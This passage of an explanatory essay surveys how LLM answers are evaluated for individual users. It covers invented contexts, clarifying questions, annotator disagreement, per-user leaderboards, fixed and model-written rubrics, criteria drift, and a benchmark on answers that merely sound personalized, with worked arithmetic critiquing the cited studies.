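Inventing a context makes the evaluator's assumptions explicit but doesn't verify them. Malaviya and colleagues used models to decide which requests needed context, what was missing and how the user would answer. GPT-4o made the final choice of those answers and also competed in one of the comparisons. This could have given it an advantage if it writes better responses for a user whose answers it chose.

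The contexts also treat every answer as a requirement to check, without marking which ones matter most. The manager might mildly prefer a friendly tone but have no use for anything that takes more than ten minutes to read. A response that gets the tone, format and reading level right but is far too long could score higher than one that gets only the length right. The study didn't test how its results changed with the number of follow-up questions.

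A verdict for an invented user therefore estimates only which answer is better if the user has the invented characteristics. This is useful for testing whether a model can adapt, but not for finding out what the person who typed the request wanted.

### Finding out by asking

An assistant can try to learn the missing facts from the user. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song et al., October 2025) introduces a benchmark for this. One model plays a user with hidden preferences, who replies truthfully but volunteers nothing. The assistant asks one question per turn and then writes an answer. A judge that has the list of preferences checks whether the answer satisfies all of them. The conversation ends in success if it does, and otherwise the assistant can continue for up to ten turns.

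The benchmark includes personalized question answering and summarization, along with the game 20 Questions, which tests only the search for hidden information. Success rates for four small models of the time ranged from 32% to 98%. When users had three hidden preferences, all four models satisfied about 90% of those asking about medical care but at most about half of those asking for shopping help.

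The order of questions affected how quickly a model found a preference. In one example, a user who avoids spicy food asks for restaurants in Mumbai. GPT-4o-mini asked about cuisine, then whether the user wanted fine dining or casual places, and found this preference on its third question. Qwen2.5-7B started with questions about regional dishes and festivals and didn't find the preference until its fifth question.

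However, the most common errors were finding a preference but neglecting it later in the conversation or applying it only partly. When the simulated user could also comment on drafts of a summary, GPT-4o-mini's success rate on patent documents rose from 64% to 100%.

The success rate is generous, because the assistant can try again after each failure and one success is enough. In real use, no judge with a list of hidden preferences tells the assistant when its answer is right. People also didn't check the verdicts; Tsaknakis and colleagues had other language models confirm that the judge followed its instructions.

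Li, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *PrefDisco*, measured whether asking was better than not asking at all. They gave 21 models questions from ten existing benchmarks, with simulated users who had different preferences about the explanation, such as how much jargon to use. Each model answered without information about the user, after asking questions, and with the full list of preferences. The alignment score is a weighted sum of ratings for the preferences that apply, and its normalized version is

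normalized alignment = 100 × (asked − generic) / (informed − generic)

where the three terms are the scores for the answer after asking, the generic answer and the answer with full information. If a generic answer scores 3.0 and a fully informed one 4.5, an answer that scores 3.3 after asking gets 20, while one that scores 2.7 gets −20.

In 61 of the 210 combinations of model and benchmark (29%), trying to personalize made the answers fit the user worse on average. Models asked only about 1.5 questions out of a possible five, and those that asked more tended to do better. Personalization also lowered accuracy, from 65.2% for generic answers to 61.8% with full information and 60.1% after asking.

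These models are now old, and both the users and the scoring rubrics came from language models. Still, the comparison with a generic answer is useful because, without it, a benchmark can credit an assistant for meeting preferences that any reasonable answer would meet.

### Is a clarifying question scored fairly?

Suppose the assistant replies to the interview question with "How much time do you have, and have you done this before?" An overlap metric would score this reply near zero because it shares almost nothing with any reference answer. A checklist has the same problem. The judge in the study by Choi and colleagues credits only what a response explicitly states, so a question with none of the required facts would earn nothing.

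Human preference labels may have a similar bias. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suggest that annotators who see a single reply tend to prefer a complete answer based on a guess over a clarifying question. Developers train assistants on such labels, which could help explain why assistants ask so few clarifying questions. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that ten older models often recognized ambiguous questions when asked whether they were ambiguous, but asked for clarification in at most about 5% of their replies to such questions.

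Zhang and colleagues instead score a clarifying question by what happens next. They simulate several users who sent the same request but expect different answers. Each user replies to the question, and the assistant then gives a final answer. The score for a reply is

score = (1/k) × Σᵢ match(final answer for user i, answer user i expects)

where k is the number of users and match is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. For a direct answer, every user gets the same final answer. If two users expect different things, a direct answer can score at most 1/2, while a good question can score 1. Ties go to the direct answer, so a question has to improve the outcome to win.

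The researchers used these scores to train models to ask better questions about short factual queries. Answers reached an F1 of 32.8 with Llama 2 as the base model, compared with 28.3 when an ordinary reward model ranked the questions and 21.4 when the model answered directly. Part of this gain may come from the simulation, because GPT-4 played the users with the expected answer in its prompt. Its replies could contain hints, even though the researchers removed any that stated the answer. F1 also rose from about 25 to 38 on unambiguous questions, which shouldn't have needed clarification.

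A simulated user's replies can also be unfair to the assistant. In *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026), the simulator gives a useful reply only if the assistant's question matches one written in advance, and otherwise returns "irrelevant". An assistant that asks about something else the user cares about therefore learns nothing from the reply, which is the same problem that reference texts have.

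Rewarding every clarifying question would also be a mistake. *TIPS* (2026) uses a judge that labels a request for clarification acceptable and a direct answer to an underspecified question unacceptable, so an assistant could score well by asking about everything. But most benchmark requests are open-ended, and people often don't want to go through a series of questions before they get an answer. In a block-building task, *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that human partners rarely asked about ambiguous wording and usually acted on their best guess.

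A fair score would include the burden of answering the assistant's question. In the earlier ratings, the applicant gives the walkthrough 4.2 and the checklist 2.6, while the manager gives them 1.8 and 4.4. Giving everyone the checklist produces an average of 3.5. If the assistant asks first, each user gets the better answer, and the average is 4.3. If having to reply lowers the applicant's rating by 0.2 points and the rating of the manager, who is in a hurry, by a full point, the average for asking falls to 3.7. This is still higher than 3.5, but the manager's rating is now 3.4, compared with 4.4 for getting the checklist right away.

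## How far can an average over many people mislead about one person?

Stating the missing facts about users' situations removes some disagreement, but people in the same situation can still have different tastes. The more evenly their opinions divide, the less often a judge that can't tell them apart can be right, and pooled ratings usually don't show how even the split is.

### The ceiling on a single verdict

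Suppose a share p of users prefers answer A and the rest prefer answer B. A judge that picks A agrees with p of them, and a judge that picks B agrees with 1 − p. The best possible verdict therefore agrees with

max(p, 1 − p)

of the users. Over several requests, the ceiling is the average of this quantity. For three requests with p = 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, it is (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.5) / 3, or 67%. A more capable judge may identify the majority's choice more often, but it can't exceed 67% without information about the user.

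Varying the verdict doesn't help either. When p is 0.6, a judge that picks A 60% of the time matches the population's split, but it agrees with users only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, compared with 60% if it always picked A.

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, apply the same reasoning to content moderation. They imagine an oracle that always outputs the label most annotators chose. It scores perfectly against majority labels but is wrong for every annotator in the minority. On a well-known dataset of toxic comments, real models had reached a ROC AUC of 0.95 against majority labels (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Even the oracle could reach only 0.73 against individual annotators' labels.

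The ceiling is an average over users, so it can hide large differences between them. Suppose 60% of users prefer A on each of 100 requests and the judge always picks A, giving it an overall accuracy of 60%. If the minority consists of different people each time, the judge may be right about 60% of the time for everyone. If the same 40% are in the minority every time, perhaps because they are always short of time, the judge is never right for them and always right for everyone else.

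### Users who change their minds

People also contradict themselves. Gordon and colleagues define a person's primary label as the one they would give most often if they judged the same item repeatedly without remembering earlier answers. Let f be the probability that a given choice departs from it. With two options, a person's two choices differ when exactly one of them is a departure, so the rate of self-disagreement is

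r = 2f(1 − f)

which gives f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2.

For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared answers to their own earlier ChatGPT queries and judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). Consistency was 74% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The 32% of cases that were inconsistent give r = 0.32 and therefore f = 0.2. The sample is very small. Because a switch to "about the same" counted as inconsistent, outright reversals may be less common than these figures suggest.

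If p now refers to primary preferences, a judge that picks A matches a user's recorded choice with probability p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f. With f = 0.2, the probabilities for the three requests are 0.74, 0.56 and 0.50, and the ceiling falls from 67% to 60%. A judge that knew every user's primary preference would match 80% of recorded choices, so knowing the user could add at most 20 percentage points instead of 33.

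Split votes therefore don't prove that tastes differ. If everyone had the same primary preference and f were 0.2, about 20% of votes would go to the other answer. With the same f, a 60–40 split in votes would correspond to primary preferences of about 67–33.

With few raters, the majority's share also comes out too high, as with the three coin-flippers earlier. With four raters and evenly divided opinion, it averages 69%, so a researcher who used it as the ceiling would set the ceiling far too high. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) reports that the estimated human ceiling for labeling emotions depends substantially on the estimator.

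A person's preferences can change for good reasons. In *DRACULA* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026), computer science researchers chose among actions that a research agent might take, such as adding a section on datasets. Five months later, 18 of them chose again for four of their earlier queries. Their new choices predicted the old ones with an F1 of 0.67, where random guessing scores about 0.5, and individual scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.95. One researcher had originally wanted a report on fall detection to open with definitions because they suited its audience. The second time, the researcher was the reader and did not need them. The study covered proposed actions, not finished answers, but it shows that an evaluator may need to know what a person wants today as well as what they usually prefer.

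### How often do people disagree about answers?

Developers who collect human preferences often publish only a pooled label for each pair of answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual judgments behind two such datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. Agreement between annotators was low, with a weighted kappa of 0.27 and 0.39 respectively. The usual release of HelpSteer2 had excluded the examples with high disagreement, so its users would have seen less disagreement than there was.

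Three of the researchers read samples of diverging pairs and identified likely causes. A pair could have several.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

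In one example, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. The choice is between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one, much like the choice between the interview walkthrough and the checklist. MultiPref's annotators also often disagreed about refusals.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and not from annotators' errors. That is plausible, but a difference in length between two answers does not show that an annotator has a lasting preference for short ones, and the annotators judged each pair only once. Even if all four had the same primary preference, they would split on 34% of pairs if each had a 10% chance of departing from it. The stronger evidence is that different annotators significantly preferred opposite answers in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, which carelessness is less likely to explain.

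Other studies look for patterns that errors wouldn't produce. *NUTMEG* (2025) uses information about annotators' subgroups to separate systematic disagreement from mistakes, although a preference that nobody else in the group shares could still look like a mistake. A study by He and colleagues found that individuals differ consistently in how often they choose "neutral". Among the ten annotators who completed both the helpfulness and harmlessness tasks, this tendency had a correlation of 0.73 across tasks. But this is a habit in how people use the response options, and it doesn't show that their taste in answers is stable.

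### What a shared score does with disagreement

Many leaderboards and reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer, or each chatbot, a strength β. The probability that a person prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β_A − β_B)

where σ is the function that converted quality gaps into probabilities in the model of position bias. If A wins 60% of comparisons, the fitted gap is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41.

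A Bradley-Terry model shared across users can give the same 60% probability of choosing response A over response B for two very different populations. In one, every user picks A 60% of the time. In the other, 60% of users always pick A and 40% always pick B. Information about the user wouldn't help a judge predict choices in the first population, but it could raise the judge's accuracy from 60% to 100% in the second.

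*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls the annotator's identity "hidden context", information that affects the votes but isn't an input to the model. The paper proves that with unlimited votes on randomly chosen pairs, a shared Bradley-Terry model ranks options by Borda count, which is an option's average probability of winning against the other options.

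With more than two answers, averaging can rank one answer first even when most users prefer a different one. Suppose a third answer to the interview question is a one-line tip. Of the users, 60% prefer the walkthrough to the checklist and the checklist to the tip. The other 40% prefer the checklist to the tip and the tip to the walkthrough. The walkthrough beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 0.60. The checklist beats the walkthrough 40% of the time and always beats the tip, so its average is 0.70. The shared model therefore ranks the checklist first.

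Votes also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes. Most would rather see other content than information about the Pell Grant, a US program for low-income students, so training on their votes makes the chatbot mention it less. This helps the majority slightly and may seriously harm students who need the grant to afford college.

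Averaging ratings takes into account how strongly people prefer a response, but it can reverse the result of a majority vote. In the earlier example, the applicant gives the walkthrough 4.2 and the checklist 2.6, while the manager gives them 1.8 and 4.4. If 55% of users resemble the applicant and 45% resemble the manager, the walkthrough wins the vote, but the checklist has the higher average rating, 3.4 against 3.1. The average also assumes that a point on the scale means the same thing to both groups.

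Zhang and colleagues tested whether trained models give less decisive scores when people are divided. They measured how well a small gap between two answers' scores identified pairs with significant disagreement, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. A Bradley-Terry model trained on MultiPref's majority labels scored 0.46 and one trained on all the individual labels scored 0.44, so neither did better than chance. An LLM judge picked a winner for 73.8% of MultiPref's diverging pairs and 73.1% of the pairs on which people agreed. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner somewhat less often for diverging pairs (57.3%) than for pairs on which people agreed (64.6%).

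A model that predicted both an average score and its spread was better at finding pairs in MultiPref that divided annotators, scoring 0.62, without losing accuracy. A developer can use it to see when a verdict won't suit everyone, but it can't predict which answer a particular user would prefer.

### A separate ranking for each user

Computing a separate ranking for each person can reveal differences that pooled rankings may hide. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) did this in *Personalized Benchmarking*, using votes from Chatbot Arena. They selected the 115 users, out of 13,383, who had voted at least 25 times, ranked 20 models from each user's votes, and compared these rankings with the global ones. The selected users had each asked 59 different questions on average.

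The researchers ranked the models in two ways. One was the Elo system from chess, which updates the ratings after every vote. Before the vote, A's expected score is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are the current ratings. A's rating then changes by 32 × (S − E_A), where S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Between models with equal ratings, the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. The other method was a Bradley-Terry model, which fits all of a user's votes at once and chooses the strengths that make them most probable.

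For each user, Gârbacea and colleagues calculated the Spearman correlation between the personal and global rankings, using only the models that the user had voted on.

| | Elo | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Lowest and highest | −0.32 to 0.90 | −0.55 to 0.75 |
| Users below 0.5 | 70% | 94% |
| Users with a significant correlation | 42.6% | 9.6% |

The mean correlation for Bradley-Terry was not significantly different from zero. Gârbacea and colleagues read its lower correlations compared with Elo as a sign that Bradley-Terry is more sensitive to individual preferences, and they suspect that Elo smooths those preferences toward the aggregate. They conclude that many users have fundamentally different preferences and that a single leaderboard is "actively misleading" for choosing a model.

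That interpretation has a problem, because both methods use the same votes, and the Elo rankings show a moderate relationship to the global ranking. The votes therefore contain that relationship, but the Bradley-Terry rankings don't show it. Elo also doesn't pull a user's ranking toward the aggregate. It uses only that user's votes and gives every model the same starting rating, so any smoothing is toward equal ratings.

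A more likely explanation is that the Bradley-Terry estimates are unstable with so few votes. Each vote involves two models, so 25 votes give each of 20 models an average of 2.5 appearances. A model of average strength that appears twice has about a 50% chance of winning both times or losing both. A model that has only won has no finite best-fitting strength, because a higher value always makes its wins more probable. Its place among other unbeaten models can depend on the software's settings.

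### Would identical users look different?

Noise could also explain much of the Elo result. If all users had identical tastes and never contradicted themselves, their rankings would still differ, because they ask different questions and a weaker model sometimes gives the better answer.

A rough calculation shows the size of the effect. Let v be the variance of the models' true win rates, and let n be the number of times each model appears in a user's votes. A single win or loss has a variance of about 0.25, so chance adds about 0.25 / n to the variance of the observed win rates. The expected correlation between observed and true win rates is then about

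√(v / (v + 0.25 / n))

If the true win rates have a standard deviation of 0.15, their variance v is 0.0225. With 2.5 appearances per model, chance adds 0.10, more than four times as much, and the expected correlation is 0.43. The table shows how this changes with the assumed spread and the number of votes.

| Standard deviation of true win rates | 25 votes | 59 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
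| 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.59 |

The observed mean of 0.43 for Elo is within this range. The calculation uses win rates in place of Elo ratings and assumes the spreads, so it doesn't show that users' tastes are the same. But a correlation of this size isn't good evidence that they differ.

*Personalized Benchmarking* does not report two checks that would help settle the question. One is split-half reliability, which means dividing each user's votes at random, ranking the models from each half, and seeing whether the two rankings resemble each other more than they resemble other users' rankings. The other is a simulation in which identical users cast as many votes as the real users did. The paper gives bootstrap confidence intervals, but these show how precisely it measured the average correlation across users, not how reliable any one user's ranking is.

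An average preference can be reproducible even when many people disagree with it. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, and random halves of the data gave nearly the same results, with split-half reliabilities of 0.975 and 0.966 in its two conditions. With enough voters, a 60–40 split is just as reproducible as a 95–5 split, so these reliabilities don't show how many individuals agree with the average.

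Gârbacea and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict each user's ratings of the models from the topics and writing style of their questions. Its error was 35% lower for Elo and 12% lower for Bradley-Terry than when predicting the average ratings for everyone. But they trained on only 97 users with 778 features each, then used the same 18 validation users to choose the network's settings and to report its error. These reductions are therefore likely overstated, and the 12% reduction in particular may not hold for new users.

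Real differences between users' rankings wouldn't necessarily reflect taste either. Someone who mostly asks about programming may rank a good coding model highly because it solves more of their problems. A judge that knows nothing about the user could still judge each of those answers correctly, because it can read the question. To show that the judge needs to know about the user, researchers have to find people who disagree about answers to the same request.

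### Different people, similar questions

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to such a test. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, had 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

Some participants happened to ask the same question. For example, seven religious and seven nonreligious people asked whether God exists. Kirk and colleagues found that preferences still differed among people who had asked the same question. Different topics can't explain these differences, but participants didn't all rate the same answers, and they didn't rate any answers again later.

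Model rankings also changed with the participants and their topics. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa. However, smaller groups produce noisier rankings. When the researchers repeatedly drew 100 people at random, chance alone changed the order of the top ten models considerably, so a single person's 25 votes are very unlikely to produce a stable ranking.

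In the US sample, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of getting the highest rating when it appeared with three others, compared with 25% for a model picked at random. As with the Chatbot Arena rankings, some of its losses may mean only that another model answered that question better.

PRISM isn't typical of everyday use, because the instructions encouraged many participants to discuss their values or controversial subjects. That probably increased disagreement. But the models were told to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, which largely removed length as a source of disagreement, and length was the most common source in *Diverging Preferences*.

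### When an average is enough

A developer who can offer only one default model can use an average to tell which one serves more people better. Kirk and colleagues simulated this decision by letting random samples of 10 to 100 participants choose a model for everyone. Larger samples were less likely to choose a model that the population rated poorly.

If an evaluator knows nothing about a user, the majority's choice is the best available guess, and often a good one. When 95% of users prefer the same answer, knowing the individual can improve accuracy by at most five percentage points. Gordon and colleagues found that correcting for disagreement made little difference in tasks such as recognizing objects in images. PRISM's participants mostly agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness were important, giving them average ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They agreed much less about the importance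 of values, creativity and diversity.

Even where tastes differ, a general answer may suit most people. In *DRACULA*, researchers accepted 82% of the actions a model proposed from the query alone and 86% of those it proposed when it also used their past choices.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that general benchmarks keep only examples on which people largely agree, so that they don't penalize models for reasonable choices on divisive requests. Gordon and colleagues object to this filtering because some users of the system will still hold the excluded opinions. Filtering suits a comparison of general ability but not a personalized evaluation.

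An average also depends on who supplies the ratings. In Kirk and colleagues' US simulation, the population as a whole fared better when 100 white participants chose the model than when a representative sample of 100 did, but nonwhite participants fared worse.

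## How can a fixed rubric miss what a user wants?

Pooled ratings hide which qualities people disagree about. A rubric makes those qualities explicit, but a fixed rubric uses the same criteria and weights for every user. Criterion mismatch occurs when these differ from what a particular user cares about. It takes three forms: the rubric omits a criterion, gives it the wrong weight or direction, or measures a surface cue instead of the quality that matters to the user.

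### How weights decide the winner

Suppose an LLM judge scores the walkthrough (answer A) and the checklist (answer B) from 1 to 5 on correctness, detail and brevity. The manager agrees with every score but weights them differently.

| | Correctness | Detail | Brevity | Judge's total | Manager's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: walkthrough | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| B: checklist | 5 | 2 | 5 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
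| Judge's weights | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | | |
| Manager's weights | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | | |

The judge's total for A, for example, is 0.5 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. The judge scores A 0.8 points higher than B, while the manager prefers B by 1.3 points.

The judge and the manager both put half the weight on correctness, but it doesn't affect the choice because both answers score 5 on it. Answer A scores 3 points higher on detail and 4 points lower on brevity, so it wins only if detail has more than 4/3 the weight of brevity. The judge gives detail four times the weight of brevity, so A wins, while the manager gives it a quarter of the weight, so the other answer wins.

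A judge can end up with weights that nobody chose deliberately. If every item counts equally, a rubric with five items on correctness, four on detail and one on brevity gives those criteria weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If a rubric states no weights, the judge effectively supplies its own. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) reviews studies in which language models often applied their own interpretation of the criteria and weighted them unevenly.

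An absent criterion has a weight of zero. If the rubric omits brevity and scales up the other two weights to total 1, A scores 5.0 and B scores 3.7. A criterion has the wrong direction if its weight has the wrong sign. Someone who finds extra detail irritating would give detail a negative weight, whereas the manager only values it less than the judge does.

### Surface cues and direction in a detailed rubric

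*Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li et al., 2026) introduces RealPref, a benchmark whose rubric has both of the other problems. The benchmark has 100 synthetic users with 1,300 preferences. One user avoids gym workouts and prefers spontaneous activities such as dancing at community events. An assistant reads the user's past conversations, then answers a question about staying active. An LLM judge receives the preference and the answer, and scores the answer from 1 to 5 on awareness of the preference, alignment with it, and general quality.

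The awareness scale requires a mention of the preference for every score from 2 to 5, because Guo and colleagues assume that an assistant that is aware of a preference will mention it. An answer that only recommends community dance events follows the preference perfectly but fits none of these levels. If the assistant adds "Since you find gym workouts monotonous", the same advice can earn at least a 3. The alignment scale partly makes up for this because it rates the advice itself, but a 5 still requires tailored explanations.

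The quality scale always reserves its top score, 5, for answers that are detailed and offer several ideas or perspectives. A user who wants one good recommendation therefore can't get an answer that both suits them and scores 5. The judge has access to the user's preference, but the rubric defines quality the same way for every user.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a test for such problems in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. A valid judge should keep its verdict when an edit leaves the quality in question unchanged, and change it when a small edit changes that quality. If the user cares only about the advice, adding a sentence that mentions the preference to otherwise identical advice should not change the verdict. The researchers also found that predictors using only surface form could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67.4% of MT-Bench's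 human votes. A judge could therefore agree with people fairly often by responding to the same surface features. This is sometimes appropriate, since length is a surface feature and the manager has good reason to care about it.

The wording of the rubric may also influence the verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that a rubric's text, without the answer, predicted LLM judges' verdicts better than chance. This is only weak evidence of a fault, because some criteria are easier to meet.

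### Why clearer wording doesn't make a rubric fit

Developers often respond to unreliable scores by making the rubric more specific. They might replace "detail" with a rule that a response earns a 5 if it explains every step with an example and a 2 if it only names the steps. Judges then have less to interpret and give more similar scores.

To see why this doesn't help the manager, let cₖ(y) be answer y's true score on criterion k, wₖ the judge's weight and vₖ the user's weight. The difference between the judge's total and the user's is

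Σₖ (wₖ − vₖ) cₖ(y) + error

where the error comes from inconsistent scoring. Clearer wording reduces the error but leaves the first term unchanged. In the example, that term is 1.2 for A and −0.9 for B, so the judge overrates A relative to B by 2.1 points, however carefully it scores each criterion. As with removing position bias, greater consistency can even make the judge wrong for the manager more often.

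RealPref reports strong agreement between raters, but this doesn't establish that its rubric is valid. After a short calibration with the rubric, two human raters reached a kappa of 0.77 on 20 answers. On 100 answers, human scores had correlations of 0.85 to 0.89 with the LLM judge's. These are good results, but the raters and the judge all used the same rubric. If the rubric overvalues answers that mention a preference, the human and LLM scores will both be too high for those answers.

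*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without human labels increased agreement among LLM judges but not their agreement with people. The paper also cites a study of essay scoring and instruction following in which representative examples and added context tended to improve judges' agreement with people, while more complex rubrics reduced it.

Detailed instructions can also change how strict a judge is without making it more accurate. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models judge whether the answers in 600 question-answer pairs were accurate. Detailed prompts lowered the judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points, but prompt design rarely affected their accuracy.

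A fixed rubric is more likely to miss what a user wants when the criterion is a matter of opinion. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five LLM judges with three people on the same answers to questions about culture. The models agreed with the people 88% as much as the people agreed with each other on task quality, but only 58% and 66% as much on two more subjective rubrics. A detailed fixed rubric is therefore most useful for standards that users share, such as factual accuracy.

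### Criteria that models write themselves

A developer can also ask a model to write the rubric. The model could add criteria that a human author overlooked, but it can tailor the rubric to a user only if it has information about that user.

In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) studied such rubrics with a framework called GER-Eval. A model receives a description of a task, such as replying helpfully to a request, and writes a name, description and scale for each criterion. It then writes scoring instructions and applies them to answers. In some conditions, the researchers also gave it example inputs, with or without a good and a bad output for each. The prompts contained no information about a user and no request to weight the criteria.

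Five models from 2024 wrote rubrics for four datasets, usually with five to eight criteria each. Across the 60 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, relevance appeared 55 times, coherence 35, accuracy 30, conciseness 27 and completeness 21. A rubric that lists both conciseness and completeness covers what each job seeker wants, but it doesn't rank the two criteria, and the job seekers disagree only about the ranking.

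Depending on the model and prompt, between 59% and 94% of the distinct criteria matched something in the datasets' human-written rubrics, so models can reproduce common standards of quality. But those human rubrics are population-level criteria, and even a perfect match wouldn't show that a rubric suits a particular user. GPT-4o, one of the models under test, also decided which criteria matched.

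Each model's scores were more consistent with each other than with human scores. Siro and colleagues had each model apply the human rubrics twice, once with sample scores in the prompt and once without. On answers from HelpSteer2, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.72 to 0.88 with each other, but only 0.31 to 0.65 with human scores. (The paper's text puts the correlation with human scores at about 0.8 to 0.9, which contradicts its table.) Correlations with human scores were 0.77 to 0.82 for casual conversation, but no higher than 0.30 for summaries of biomedical papers.

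Results for individual criteria were weaker. Without sample scores, the models' ratings on HelpSteer2 correlated with human ratings at 0.26 to 0.54 for verbosity and 0.01 to 0.34 for helpfulness. These figures are imprecise because each dataset had only 50 items. But it makes sense that models and people would agree more about verbosity than about helpfulness, which depends more on the reader.

Different models can also apply the same rubric differently. When other models applied GPT-4o's rubric for conversation, their scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.72 to 0.80 for coherence, but at only 0.30 to 0.38 for politeness and 0.20 to 0.59 for humor. Replacing the judge could therefore change the results even if the rubric stayed the same.

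*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares rubrics on 1,147 pairs of answers and finds that judges perform substantially better with expert-written rubrics than with model-written ones. However, the experts derived their criteria strictly from the instructions in each request. If a request doesn't say how much time the user has, an expert knows no more about that than a model does.

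### Criteria that people revise as they grade

Asking users to write their own rubrics would avoid some of this guesswork, but people often don't know all their criteria until they see answers. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) call this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* They observed it while nine professional developers tried EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and writes automatic checks for those criteria. The developer grades some outputs thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and EvalGen selects the checks that best match these grades.

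The developers evaluated a model that extracted up to three well-known people or other entities from each of 100 tweets. Their criteria drifted as some developers added new ones after seeing new kinds of bad output and others reinterpreted the ones they had. For example, two developers first rejected any output with an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns.

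Developers could also mean different things by the same criterion. Every developer had a criterion against hashtags in the output, but one wanted the model to ignore "#Nike", while another wanted it to extract "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which only looked for the hashtag character, so it suited the second developer but not the first. A third developer said of the hashtag rule, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

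Early grades can then become a poor guide to what a user wants. One developer twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't believe was bad, to stay consistent with their previous grades. An evaluator that learned from those grades would learn a standard the developer no longer held. Shankar and colleagues asked the nine developers whether the final checks matched the grades they had given. Their answers ranged from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with a median of 4.

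A separate experiment compared EvalGen with SPADE, a system that chooses criteria without human input. On product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad outputs, while SPADE's nine checks caught 49%. Both wrongly rejected 39% of the good ones. One of SPADE's checks was meant to detect negative content but searched for specific phrases such as "never order" and "disappointed". The comparison favors EvalGen somewhat, because the researchers chose its criteria and also graded the outputs.

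The user study was small, gave each developer at most 40 minutes with the tool, and involved people testing a system rather than asking for advice. But a user's criteria could easily change in the same way. After reading one sample reply in the walkthrough, the applicant might realize they want one for every question. Unlike the inconsistent choices in the previous section, this change would have a reason, because the applicant learned something from the answer. Shankar and colleagues suspect criteria may never fully settle, since they partly depend on the outputs people have seen. If so, even a rubric learned from a user's history would need regular updating.

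*Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) builds on this finding with Attune, a tool that derives scoring rules from examples so that users don't have to state all their criteria in advance. Changing standards also make it harder to tell whether a system has improved. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) deals with this by having people rate the same control ideas in two rounds. If someone rates them half a point higher the second time, the researchers subtract half a point from that person's new ratings of AI-generated ideas.

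### Imitating personalization

Some developers use a single criterion to judge how personalized an answer is, but an answer can sound personal without using any information about the user. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) demonstrate this in *APM*, which introduces the Arbitrary Preference Mapping benchmark.

Qwen3.5-27B answered each of 100 requests from UltraChat, a dataset of chatbot conversations, three times: without a special instruction, with an instruction to write as if it knew the user well, and with an instruction to be warm. The much smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B also answered each request without a special instruction. Neither model had any information about the user.

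The judge, gpt-oss-120b, rated each answer's quality and personalization. It rated personalization three times: without information about a user, with a randomly chosen list of attributes, and with a description of a fictional person.

| Answers from | Quality | Personalization: no user information | Personalization: attributes | Personalization: persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27B model | 8.06 | 1.90 | 4.87 | 0.81 |
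| 0.8B model | 4.98 | 1.55 | 3.41 | 0.68 |
| 27B, as if it knew the user | 6.46 | 8.89 | 5.48 | 1.78 |
| 27B, warm | 7.62 | 3.92 | 5.56 | 1.10 |

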